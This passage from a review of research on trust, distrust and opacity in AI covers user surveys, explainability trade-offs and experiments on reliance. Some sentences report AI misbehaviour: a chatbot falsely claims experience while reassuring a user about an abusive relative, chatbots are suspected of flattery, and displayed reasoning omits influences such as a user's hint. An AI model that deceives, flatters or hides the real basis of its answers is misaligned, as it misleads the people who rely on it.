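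Colville and Ostern (2024), in *Trust and Distrust in GAI Applications*, analysed Reddit conversations and described three types of ChatGPT user: Pragmatic Adopters, Curious Explorers and Skeptical Observers. They found that distrust can make people more critical and cautious without making them reject AI, and that it is most helpful to people who understand AI well. This resembles the paralegal's approach to her chatbot. But someone who sees trust and distrust as a single scale could say that cautious users just trust ChatGPT less than enthusiastic ones do. What people write on Reddit about being careful may also differ from what they do when a deadline is close.

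Pan, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *AI literacy and trust*, followed 116 undergraduates in 23 project teams that worked with generative AI for a semester. They sorted the students' attitudes to the AI as a teammate into trust, distrust and ambivalence. The ambivalence category is useful because an average would hide mixed attitudes. But it is evidence that trust and distrust are separate dimensions only if the students in it had strong reasons for both, rather than being undecided.

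Pan and colleagues also found that knowing more about AI predicted greater trust in it, but that AI literacy could make students more hesitant to use it in future. If both effects occur in the same students, knowledge doesn't just move them along a single scale from distrust to trust. But students who have learned which tasks AI does well might simply use it more for those tasks and less for others.

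### The tool, its makers and its effects on society

When people say they distrust AI, they may mean that a particular tool gives wrong answers, that they suspect the company behind it, or that they fear what AI will do to other people. Someone can have any one of these attitudes without the others. One instructor in Lyu and colleagues' survey objected that developers had built the models by infringing the copyright of scholars and artists. Another argued that generative AI's energy and water use makes it hard to justify in the classroom. Neither objection is about whether the tools give accurate answers.

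Lyu and colleagues say some instructors showed "blind distrust" because they rejected AI without having used it or without giving clear reasons. One banned it from classes despite having no experience with it. But people can object to a chatbot's energy use, or to students cheating with it, without having tried it. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that this distrust may concern particular aspects of AI rather than the technology as a whole.

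In interviews with 95 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, students, including AI enthusiasts, said that AI had increased distrust among students and between students and teachers. A student may trust ChatGPT's explanations but distrust her classmates because she suspects they had it write their essays.

Volpato and colleagues' participants also distinguished the tool from its maker. Seventeen of the 24 felt safer from judgment or gossip when confiding in a chatbot than in a person, while six feared losing control of their personal data. A participant they call April, who was in both groups, liked that a chatbot cannot form opinions about its users but doubted that the company had "pure intentions" in storing what users tell the chatbot. Separate scales for the chatbot and the company would record both views.

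But distrust of a company can lead people to distrust its tool's answers. Twelve participants worried about flattery, addiction or isolation. One of them, Owen, suspected that chatbots comfort people because a company would lose customers if its chatbot kept disagreeing with them. In one of Owen's chats, the chatbot reassured Owen that an abusive relative would not come looking for Owen. It falsely claimed to have seen many people in that situation, none of whom had been found by their abusers. Someone who suspects a commercial motive for reassurance has a reason to doubt a statement like this.

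Pollsters often ask about several of these things together. The University of Kansas' *Worldwide, faculty express optimism about AI; in the U.S., not so much* cites a Pew Research Center poll in which half of Americans felt more concern than excitement about generative AI. In the same poll, 53% expected it to reduce creativity and half expected it to damage relationships. These are worries about society, and a person can have them while trusting a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet. The first question also measures only the balance between concern and excitement, so it cannot identify people with mixed feelings.

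Asking separately about trust and distrust can show whether they are separate attitudes only if the questions are about the same thing. Suppose each person has one opinion of how accurate chatbots are and another of how AI affects society, each on a single scale from bad to good, and the two opinions correlate at .4. If a pollster asks how far people trust chatbots' answers and how far they fear AI's effect on society, the two sets of answers will correlate at −.4, apart from random error, and a factor analysis will find two factors. The pollster might conclude that trust and distrust are separate, even though each opinion has a single scale. Having different opinions about different things could also explain the answers of the faculty who expect AI to customise learning and weaken critical thinking, and those of the instructors in Lyu and colleagues' survey.

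A vague survey question can make trust and distrust look like opposites when they are separate attitudes. People asked whether they trust "AI" and whether they distrust "AI" may answer both questions from a general liking or dislike of new technology, even if they have separate hopes and fears about the chatbot they use every day.

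## Trusting what a system does while distrusting how it works

Even when a question concerns one tool and one task, people may judge both what the tool does and how it works. A doctor may be confident that a program reads heart tracings correctly, but uneasy that nobody can tell her how it does so. In Lee and See's terms, she trusts its performance but not its process. She may not be a good example for the two-dimensional model, although she seems to trust and distrust the same program for the same job. Her unease may not be distrust, and even if it is, it concerns a different aspect of the program than her trust does.

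### What a user can observe

Users can judge a system's performance by checking its answers. Suppose the paralegal looks up 100 of her chatbot's references and finds that all are genuine. If 3% of its references were false, she would have only about a 5% chance of seeing no false ones in 100 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). She can therefore be fairly sure the error rate is below 3%, at least for the kind of reference she has been asking for.

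She learns much less about how the chatbot found them. A chatbot that searches a legal database and one that generates references from patterns in text could both get 100 well-known cases right. They would probably differ on obscure cases, but she won't notice the difference until she asks about some.

She could learn about the process in other ways, such as taking a course on language models, but this might lower her trust. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Those who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it at 3.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.85 for less frequent users. But students who said they understood how large language models work averaged 3.06, compared with 3.35 for those who did not or were unsure, a difference that was only just statistically significant. One postgraduate,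 whom they call Ishaan, said he was cautious partly because he knew the model is based on text sources, and partly because he had looked up references that did not exist. People can therefore distrust a process because of what they know about it, as well as because they can't see it.

### Two reactions to a hidden process

When people cannot see how a system works, some conclude only that they have no basis for trusting its method. Another student in Bouyzourn and Birch's study, Fernanda, said she did not know whether ChatGPT's information came from credible sources. She resembles Albert, who had few reasons to trust his roofer but did not suspect him of anything. Other people treat concealment as a warning sign because they think a company with a sound and fair method would be happy to show it. Only this second group distrusts the system, because they expect it to fail or do harm.

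How reasonable the suspicion is depends on why people cannot see the process. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) summarises Burrell's distinction between opacity caused by corporate or state secrecy, by people's lack of technical knowledge, and by the complexity of machine learning. A company that keeps its method secret may have something to hide, but complexity is not a sign of bad intentions, because even the engineers cannot follow the process.

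Users cannot always tell secrecy from complexity. During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials blamed a "very complex algorithm" after a vaccine plan put administrators ahead of frontline healthcare workers. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* that the algorithm was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand, so anyone who suspected the officials of using complexity as an excuse would have been right.

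A survey that asks only whether people understand how a system works cannot separate suspicion from a lack of grounds for trust. More specific statements could:

| Statement | Someone with no basis for trust | Someone who sees a warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| I cannot tell how the AI reaches its answers. | Agrees | Agrees |
| I know too little about its method to say whether it is sound. | Agrees | Probably disagrees |
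| The company hides the method because users would object to it. | Has no opinion | Agrees |

The survey would also need a "no opinion" option, so that people with no view of the company's motives do not have to choose the middle of the scale.

In their study of Reddit posts, Pessianzadeh and colleagues separated opaqueness from malevolence, which helps to distinguish not knowing from suspecting bad intentions. But they counted both as kinds of distrust, so their distrust total could include a post by someone like Fernanda. Their "deception" category included both dishonesty and hallucination (an AI system making things up), so a complaint about an invented reference would fit it even if the user suspected nobody of lying.

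### Choosing between accuracy and explanation

Many people want AI systems to be explainable, but this does not show how much accuracy they would give up for it. Shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Nussberger and colleagues published seven studies of both this preference and the tradeoff with accuracy, involving 2,475 people in the United States and the United Kingdom.

In one study, 170 Americans read about twenty uses of AI and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that each system be explainable in non-technical terms "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Representative samples from two countries gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68. Another 261 Americans rated systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% accurate. Explanations mattered slightly less to them for the more accurate systems,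 but the average rating was at least 3.72 at every level of accuracy.

Nussberger and colleagues then asked participants to choose between accuracy and explainability. For each of five decisions, such as who should get a vaccine or a job, participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The average score was −0.36 among 112 people and −0.32 in a representative American sample of 1,344, with negative scores meaning a preference for accuracy. High stakes had led people to rate explanations as more important when there was no trade-off, but when people had to choose, high stakes made them favor accuracy more. This shift towards accuracy was very small in the larger sample.

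The overall preference for accuracy was also modest. The reported test statistics imply that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the average was about a quarter of a standard deviation from indifference. The slider may have favoured accuracy, since an AI that is not at all accurate is useless however well someone can explain it. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more appealing.

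If most participants had seen opacity as a warning sign, they would probably have avoided opaque systems when the stakes were high. Their choices fit better with wanting an explanation without being suspicious. However, people who have just read that a system is completely accurate have little reason to suspect it of making mistakes.

Discussion of detailed cases can produce a different pattern. As van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) describe in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, 36 people in Manchester and Coventry served on two citizens' juries in 2019. Over five days, they heard expert witnesses and compared three systems. One was more accurate than human experts but gave no explanation, one matched the experts and gave a partial explanation, and one was less accurate than the experts but fully explained. The jurors voted as follows:

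| Decision | Most accurate, no explanation | Expert-level, partial explanation | Least accurate, full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 31 | 5 | 0 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 33 | 2 | 1 |
| Recruiting staff | 9 | 20 | 7 |
| Criminal justice | 8 | 13 | 15 |

One juror compared a kidney match to the lottery, where winners need to know they have won but not the order in which the balls came out. For recruitment, jurors wanted explanations so that rejected candidates could improve. For criminal justice, they worried that the data was subjective or biased and doubted that an AI could judge whether someone would reoffend.

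Jurors may have voted this way because a patient and a hospital both want the correct diagnosis, whereas a suspect and the police may want different outcomes. High stakes alone cannot explain the votes, because a wrong decision can be very serious in criminal justice as well as in medicine. Jurors may also have doubted that "accurate" meant much when the system had learned from biased decisions. But the witnesses also differed. Those in the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney, while those in the other cases were people who might use the systems, such as recruitment staff.

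### Patients and doctors

Patients in more recent surveys give explanations more weight. For *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. The patients generally supported the use of AI, but preferred explainable systems and wanted physicians to lead decisions.

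*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes Haggenmüller and co-authors' survey of dermatology patients. The survey used conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each feature of a product matters from people's preferences between combinations of features. Explainability received 26.6% of the total weight and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. Among patients who had used AI before, the figures were 29.5% and 16.0%. 41.6% of patients said they would not rely on an AI if neither they nor their clinician could trace its decisions.

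These results may not contradict the juries' medical votes, because a conjoint weight depends on how much the options differ. If one system is 94% accurate and another 95%, most people will care more about other differences, even if they would never accept a system that is 60% accurate. The 41.6% who would refuse an untraceable system are stronger evidence that opacity matters by itself. However, people can refuse to rely on a system because they have no basis for trusting it, without expecting it to do harm.

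Doctors' answers also depend on whether they have to choose between explanations and accuracy. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but the question did not require them to give up any accuracy for it. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 British clinicians about software that interprets electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Most said they did not need to know how a future AI reached its decision, as long as somebody guaranteed high accuracy. One emergency doctor wanted to know less, because doctors already have too much to deal with. Another clinician pointed out that experienced doctors partly rely on gut instinct, which is hard to explain too.

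Most of the same clinicians distrusted the software they already had. They called it "wildly inaccurate" and "dangerous", and some had learned early in their training to ignore it. One was terrified when a monitor reported a serious heart attack that the clinician could not see in the recording. Their distrust came mainly from watching the software make mistakes, although one noted that it was already a black box, so they were nearly the opposite of the doctor who trusts a program's performance but distrusts its process. However, nobody can guarantee a future system's accuracy, and the clinicians might want explanations once they had to use one without that guarantee.

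### Whether a good record is enough

Some philosophers argue that the clinicians are right to put accuracy first. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) sets out Alex John London's 2019 version of this argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. London holds that patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor can explain it. Because a less accurate system puts patients at risk, he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless they bring compensating benefits. Plausible explanations can also mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved them wrong.

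Durán and Jongsma explain what kind of record could justify belief in an opaque system's results. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a doctor may believe that a program has calculated the right dose of chemotherapy if the program is a reliable process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four signs of reliability:

- Developers have checked the program against known solutions and experimental data.
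- Its results reflect the central features of the model and not an artefact of how the developers simplified it.
- Similar systems have a history of successes and failures that people can examine.
- Experts have assessed it.

None of these requires anyone to follow the program's calculations. Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations solve the problem, because a second program meant to explain the first may be just as opaque. But they do not think reliability settles what a doctor should do. Two doctors may both believe a warning that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, but one may give antibiotics at once while the other, concerned about side effects, waits for symptoms.

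One reply is that a good record may not carry over to new cases. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine a toxic factory that causes severe cancers in one postal district. An algorithm learns to diagnose a serious cancer whenever a scan from that district is unclear. This is correct until the factory closes, and then the algorithm diagnoses too many serious cancers. Doctors may not notice, because a patient who has had an unnecessary operation looks much like one whose operation was a success. Many algorithms also change as they receive new data, unlike aspirin, whose mechanism stays the same.

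Opacity also makes errors harder to trace. Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as safer than average because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. A hospital that used these predictions to decide who needed intensive care would have endangered patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which doctors could see the effect of asthma and correct it. A defender of London could answer that hospitals should use a system only for tasks on which they have tested it. That would have prevented this mistake, but somebody has to choose the right tests, and seeing how the model makes predictions helps them do so.

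People affected by an opaque system's decision also have less chance to contest it. Véliz and colleagues argue that if such a system recommends chemotherapy, the patient cannot find out whether it prioritized a longer life over avoiding pain. Durán and Jongsma think the real problem in such cases is lack of choice, and that the system could list several treatments with their risks. This seems a good answer for patients, who can turn down a treatment, but it helps much less with a parole decision. A prisoner who thinks the system has made a mistake about him gains little from knowing that it is right about most prisoners.

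### An example with 1,000 cases

Hatherley and colleagues add that a system's accuracy is not the same as the accuracy of the doctors who use it. A less accurate system could lead to better decisions if doctors can tell when to overrule it.

Suppose two programs decide whether each of 1,000 patients has a disease. The opaque program makes 50 errors and the intelligible one makes 100. Assume that doctors accept everything the opaque program tells them, but sometimes overrule the intelligible one. If they catch *c* of its errors and wrongly overrule *w* of its correct answers, the number of errors left is

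100 − *c* + *w*

This is below 50 only if *c* − *w* is more than 50. Doctors who never overrule a correct answer have to catch 51 of the 100 errors. But the program also gives 900 correct answers, so even a small tendency to overrule those makes the task much harder:

| Correct answers wrongly overruled | Errors doctors must catch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 51 |
| 9 (1%) | 60 |
| 18 (2%) | 69 |
| 45 (5%) | 96 |
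| 50 or more (about 5.6%) | Impossible |

Explanations therefore have to help doctors tell the program's wrong answers from its right ones. If they only make doctors more willing to overrule the program, results could get worse.

Doctors can overrule the opaque program too. If they catch 15 of its 50 errors and wrongly overrule 5 correct answers, the total is 40 errors, and the intelligible program needs a net gain of at least 61 to do better. But Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's advice even when following it would give better results, especially if the system seems opaque. If doctors catch 10 of the opaque program's errors but reject 38 of its 950 correct answers, the total is 78 errors, and the intelligible program needs a net gain of only 23.

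Some research suggests that explanations may not help doctors this much. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* cites a study by Nagendran and co-authors in which AI advice strongly influenced doctors' prescriptions, but adding an explanation did not increase that influence. This result does not show whether the explanations helped doctors choose which advice to follow. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* warns of a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation makes people trust wrong advice. If that happened in the example, doctors would catch fewer of the intelligible program's 100 errors.

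The example also treats all errors as equally bad, although missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary test. And it assumes that making a program intelligible makes it less accurate. Hatherley and colleagues report that Cynthia Rudin disputes this, especially for data made up of meaningful measurements, as medical data often is. If an intelligible program also made only 50 errors, doctors using it would end up with fewer errors than if they always followed an opaque program, as long as they caught more errors than they added by overruling correct answers.

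### Two attitudes or two aspects

Someone who trusts an AI system's performance and distrusts its process has made two judgements, but this does not require separate scales for trust and distrust. It fits the "one scale applied twice" objection well. The doctor could be near the top of the scale for performance and near the bottom for process, or in the middle for process if she has no idea how the program works.

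Researchers who measure different aspects of trust usually treat each one as a kind of trust that can be high or low. Everett and colleagues describe a model that separates performance trust, which concerns reliability and competence, from moral trust, which concerns whether a system is ethical and sincere. They note that a system can be "reliable but unethical". Many people strongly distrust autonomous weapons on moral grounds, for example, even though such weapons could be more efficient than soldiers. A factor analysis might well find two factors here, but they would be two kinds of trust rather than trust and distrust.

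People also seem able to combine these aspects into one overall judgement. In Bouyzourn and Birch's survey, ChatGPT's perceived expertise and ethical risk were the strongest predictors of students' overall trust, and transparency had a smaller effect. The jurors combined accuracy and explanation when they voted for a single system, and weighted them differently in medicine than in criminal justice.

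To test whether trust and distrust are separate attitudes, a study would need to ask people to rate both their trust and their distrust of how a system works, apart from what it does. None of the studies of accuracy and explanation described here did this.

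## What describing AI as a black box does to reliance

People often call an AI system a black box when they cannot see or follow how it works. Such a system may perform well or badly, but hearing it called a black box might still change what people do with its advice. A paralegal who hears this about her chatbot might distrust it more, and so use it less. Or she might decide there is no point in questioning something nobody understands, and accept more of its references without looking them up. That would be a mistake, because she can look up a reference without knowing how the chatbot produced it.

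Researchers have hardly tested how the phrase "black box" itself affects reliance. Their experiments instead vary what people read about a system, whether they see an explanation of its output, or how much of the model they can follow.

### What the phrase covers

The phrase "black box" comes from electrical engineering. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby described an engineer who is given a sealed box with terminals for input and output. The engineer can send in any signals, watch what comes out, and must work out from this what is inside. People can therefore test Ashby's black box thoroughly without opening it.

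In AI, "black box" covers all three kinds of opacity that Burrell distinguished in 2016: secrecy, users' lack of technical knowledge, and complexity that even experts cannot follow. They need different remedies. A company can end secrecy by publishing its method, and a short course may teach users enough to follow a simple formula. But if a company published a large neural network and trained its users, they still could not follow the network's calculations.

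Current language models can be opaque in all three ways. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, call the models' internal logic inherently opaque. Anyone can download a model with public weights and read every number in it, and researchers can trace parts of some calculations, but this is far from enough to follow how the model reached a particular answer.

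Many chatbots also display some reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is text that the model generates, though it looks like a view into the box. It can affect the answer, because the model uses it as input for what comes next, but it may leave out other things that affected the answer. For example, if a user hints at the answer she wants, the model may follow the hint without mentioning it in the displayed reasoning. Hunsicker and colleagues note that language models are very good at producing plausible explanations, and that methods for explaining AI output may only approximate the real reasons for it.

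### Telling people that nobody can follow the model

Ashoori and Weisz (2019), in *In AI We Trust?*, came closest to testing the label. They asked 320 people to read two descriptions, one of how a court would set a prison sentence and one of how a meal service would plan a customer's meals. Each description listed six facts about the process, which the researchers varied at random. One of these was whether people who examined the AI model could understand exactly why it had made a decision. Participants then rated the process from 1 to 4:

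| Average rating | People can understand the model | People cannot understand the model |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Reliability | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Technical competence | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Liking and confidence | 2.4 | 2.0 |

All four differences were statistically significant, and each was roughly half a standard deviation. The descriptions did not include how accurate any model was, so the lower ratings for reliability and competence suggest that participants inferred poor performance from an opaque process. One participant wrote that the AI could "just be picking random items".

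Other participants responded as if someone were keeping the model secret, although this part of the description did not mention secrecy. One would trust only an AI whose makers were open about how it worked, and another wanted the sentencing model to be open-source. The phrase "black box" has the same problem, since people who hear it may assume a company is hiding something when the real obstacle is complexity.

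Information about how developers had trained and tested the model mattered at least as much as whether people could understand the model. Trustworthiness averaged 2.4 when this information was available and 2.0 when it wasn't, and one participant took its absence as a sign that "they are hiding something". A company that cannot make its model understandable can still describe the data it used and report the model's accuracy.

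The ratings do not show whether opacity raised distrust or only lowered trust. Ashoori and Weisz asked participants whether they were wary of the process, but they reversed the answers and averaged them with answers about liking the process and having confidence in it. This average was 0.4 points lower for opaque models. Wariness could have risen by 0.4 points while liking and confidence each fell by 0.4, or wariness could have stayed the same while liking and confidence each fell by 0.6.

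The study also measured attitudes, not reliance, because participants never received advice from the models. Ashoori and Weisz call the opaque models black boxes in their paper, but the sample descriptions they print do not use the phrase.

Participants in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) gave similar reasons for withholding trust, but considered a system more trustworthy if human experts could evaluate its output. This suggests one way opacity could lead to less checking. A patient who hears that her doctor reviews an opaque program's results may leave the checking to the doctor. That is reasonable if the doctor checks, but not if the doctor also assumes nobody can question the program.

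General descriptions of AI seem to have less effect. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 280 Italians to read a history of AI, an account of its abilities, or a recipe for tiramisu. Participants then imagined using six AI systems, two each for medicine, insurance and personal relationships. In each pair, one system made recommendations and the other generated something new.

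Compared with the recipe, neither text about AI significantly changed how much participants trusted the systems or how willing they were to follow them. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to follow averaged 4.51 after the account of AI's abilities, 4.30 after the recipe and 4.25 after the history. The system's purpose mattered much more. Participants trusted AI most in insurance, slightly less in medicine and least in personal relationships. They also trusted recommendation systems more than generative ones, except in medicine, where the generative system created a diet plan and may have seemed like a recommendation system.

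These results do not show that calling AI a black box is harmless, because neither text seems to have been about opacity. The account of AI's abilities was also hard to follow, with an average rating of 3.22 out of 5 for comprehensibility, compared with 4.58 for the recipe. Ashoori and Weisz's descriptions may have had more effect because they were about the exact process people were rating. Even a description that changes attitudes may not change behaviour much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels lowered trust in a flattering chatbot but had limited effect on whether people took its advice.

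### Showing people an explanation

In other experiments, only some users see an explanation of the AI's output. This tests the effect of the "black box" label indirectly at best, because people who see no explanation may never think about what is missing, whereas calling the system a black box draws their attention to it.

Hunsicker and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's estimate of how well the applicant suited the job. The estimates were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, had affected the estimate.

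For the inaccurate estimates, the researchers also made the bars too negative. For example, one applicant had above-average grades, but the chart showed grades having a strong negative effect. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could see that something was wrong.

Hunsicker and colleagues expected the charts to expose the errors, but people who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate estimates than people who did not. The charts made little difference when the estimates were accurate. The effect was small. Seeing the charts explained only about 3% of the variation in how far people moved away from the inaccurate estimates (r = −.17). The researchers found this effect in an exploratory analysis, after the data had failed to support their original prediction, so other researchers should try to replicate it.

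Participants noticed many of the errors. Their own ratings differed from the inaccurate estimates by about 27 points on average, compared with about 15 points for the accurate ones. Those who saw charts felt they understood the algorithm better (an average of 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58). But they did not report more trust in it, so a study that asked only about trust would have missed the effect on reliance.

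Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that an explanation may persuade people whatever it contains. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak provide some support for this in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*. They found that people who merely believe they can access an explanation may feel they understand an algorithm, even if they never read the explanation, and that this feeling can lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. But the charts' content could also have persuaded Hunsicker and colleagues' participants, because a row of negative bars seems to justify a low score to someone who doesn't look at the CV. Giving a third group meaningless charts would have helped to show whether the content mattered.

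Explanations can also lead specialists to trust an AI too much. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts in marking brief disturbances in sleep recordings rated their trust in an AI that helped them. They gave a black-box version an average of 7.3 and a version with explanations 8.8. They rated their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4, so they trusted the AI with explanations slightly more than themselves. The researchers regard this as misplaced trust.

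One of these specialists wrote that the black box made them think about why it might have marked something, while with the other version they looked at why it did. For this person, at least, opacity seems to have encouraged independent thought, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it gave people an excuse not to check.

Explanations do not always increase trust, though. In a 2025 review of experiments on trust and explanations, Visser and colleagues found that the effects on trust were mostly moderately positive. Many experiments had mixed or inconclusive results, and clearly negative effects were less common, especially in studies of behaviour. The tally does not show how large the effects were, and it counts some papers more than once.

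Higher trust is also not always better. Visser and colleagues point out that a good explanation will sometimes lower trust, because it can reveal that a system is wrong. They highlight experiments by Wang and Yin, who recorded separately whether people followed correct and incorrect advice. In one, showing people which features mattered most to a model slightly improved their reliance overall and reduced under-reliance, but also slightly increased over-reliance, which an average trust score would not have shown.

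### Letting people see a simpler model

Developers can also do without a separate explanation by using a model that people can follow directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) is the classic test of this approach. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model.

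The model predicted an apartment's price from either eight features or only two, its floor area and number of bathrooms. Some participants saw how much each feature added to or subtracted from the price. Others saw only which features went into a box labelled "model". The researchers chose the apartments and adjusted the models so that the two-feature and eight-feature versions nearly always made the same predictions, so differences in how people behaved came from how the researchers presented the model, not its accuracy.

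In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But they did not follow its predictions significantly more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box.

People who saw a model's workings were also worse at correcting its largest mistakes. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the second and third raised its predicted price by $700,000, when the price should have been much lower. Participants who saw only a black box moved further from the model's prediction than those who could see how much it added for each bathroom.

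Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with lower prices. It disappeared in a third, in which participants made their own estimates before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people who saw a message highlighting the unusual apartments. The researchers think the black box helped because people who saw the model's workings were overloaded with information and failed to notice how strange the apartments were.

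Participants in the first experiment also received a flat fee of $2.50, so they lost no money if their estimates were bad. Since trust matters most when people could be harmed, a buyer with her own savings at stake might react differently to a model whose workings she cannot see.

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment with more realistic consequences. Employees at a large fashion company decided how many products to send to each shop, using two models that performed similarly, one intelligible and one opaque. When they felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque model and made better decisions with it.

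From interviews, DeStefano and colleagues concluded that employees sometimes rejected the intelligible model's advice because they overestimated how well they understood it. MIT Sloan describes the opaque model as harder to question, which fits the idea that opacity discourages people from challenging a system. But employees may also have accepted the opaque model's advice because respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. That is a fairly good reason to rely on a model they couldn't follow, and it is quite different from giving up on checking.

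### Human experts are opaque too

People usually can't see how a doctor reaches a decision any more than they can see how an AI does, but they rarely call doctors black boxes. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments with 2,699 people that help explain why. People overestimated how well they understood doctors' decisions, and so believed they understood doctors better than algorithms. Cadario and colleagues argue that people are reluctant to use medical AI both because of this false sense of understanding doctors and because algorithms feel hard to understand.

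Psychologists can reveal such an illusion by asking people to rate their understanding of something, explain it in detail, and then rate it again. Someone may be sure she knows how a doctor recognises skin cancer until she has to describe which marks the doctor looks for and how much weight each gets. People probably find doctors easier to understand than programs because they are more inclined to imagine how they would make the decision themselves when a doctor is making it.

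Calling only the program a black box could strengthen this illusion. A patient who rejects an opaque program and asks a doctor instead cannot follow the doctor's process either, and she is worse off if the program is more accurate. The label may therefore make people more wary of AI without making them more careful about whose advice they take.

An explanation could reduce the contrast by making people feel they understand the program. But Ostinelli and colleagues' results suggest that this feeling can be an illusion too. In that case, people would rely more on the program without getting better at judging it.

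### Whether the label raises distrust or discourages checking

These studies offer little evidence that calling a system a black box lowers reliance by raising distrust. Ashoori and Weisz's participants rated opaque models lower, but they may have lost trust without becoming more wary. In the studies that gave people advice, opacity sometimes lowered reliance, but mainly on wrong advice. In Hunsicker and colleagues' study, people without charts moved further from inaccurate estimates. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study, people who saw a black box moved further from the model's price for the apartment with three bathrooms. General distrust should have lowered reliance on good advice too, but the charts made little difference when the estimates were accurate, and the black box made no significant difference for ordinary apartments. The fashion company's employees even accepted more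 advice from the opaque model when they were uncertain.

If the label instead discourages checking, people who hear it should follow wrong advice more often. The fashion study only partly fits this prediction, since the employees who accepted more of the opaque model's advice also made better decisions. The experiments with job applicants and apartments suggest the opposite, because people who saw less of how the system worked were sometimes better at correcting its errors.

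But these experiments compare opaque systems with more transparent ones, and transparency can itself create overconfidence. Calling a system a black box changes what people believe about it without making it any more or less opaque, so the label's effect on reliance could be quite different.

The attitude measures also make it hard to tell whether distrust changed. Guidi and colleagues asked about trust but not distrust, as did Hunsicker and colleagues. The sleep study included a scale from "trustworthy" to "suspicious", so participants could not choose both. Visser and colleagues recommend measuring trust and distrust separately in experiments on explanations, which would also help in studies of black-box descriptions.

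A direct test would give everyone the same chatbot and advice, but tell only some of them that the chatbot is a black box. Researchers would need to record which advice people checked, and whether they followed the advice when it was right and when it was wrong. Suppose the chatbot gives 100 references, of which 80 are genuine and 20 are false, and that two users would normally accept them all. After hearing the label, one user rejects a fifth of each kind, accepting 64 genuine references and 16 false ones. The other looks up the references that seem doubtful, and accepts 76 genuine ones and 4 false ones. Both accept 80 references, so the overall acceptance rate would not show that only the second user has become better at spotting errors.

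The researchers should also vary the reason they give for the opacity. Some participants could read that the company keeps its method secret, and others that even its engineers cannot follow the calculations. If only the claim of secrecy raised distrust, people would be reacting more to the company's motives than to the hidden process. Another group could read that human experts' reasoning is also hard to follow, which would show how much the label's effect depends on AI seeming unusually opaque.

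## Whether distrust improves the use of AI advice: the proposal and the experiments

Some researchers want people to distrust AI more. Every current system makes mistakes, and a user who expects mistakes should catch more of them, as the paralegal does when she looks up her chatbot's references. But distrust can lead people to reject good advice, so it helps only if they can tell which answers to distrust. In the most direct test of the idea, telling people to be sceptical did not help them.

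### Trust with some distrust beside it

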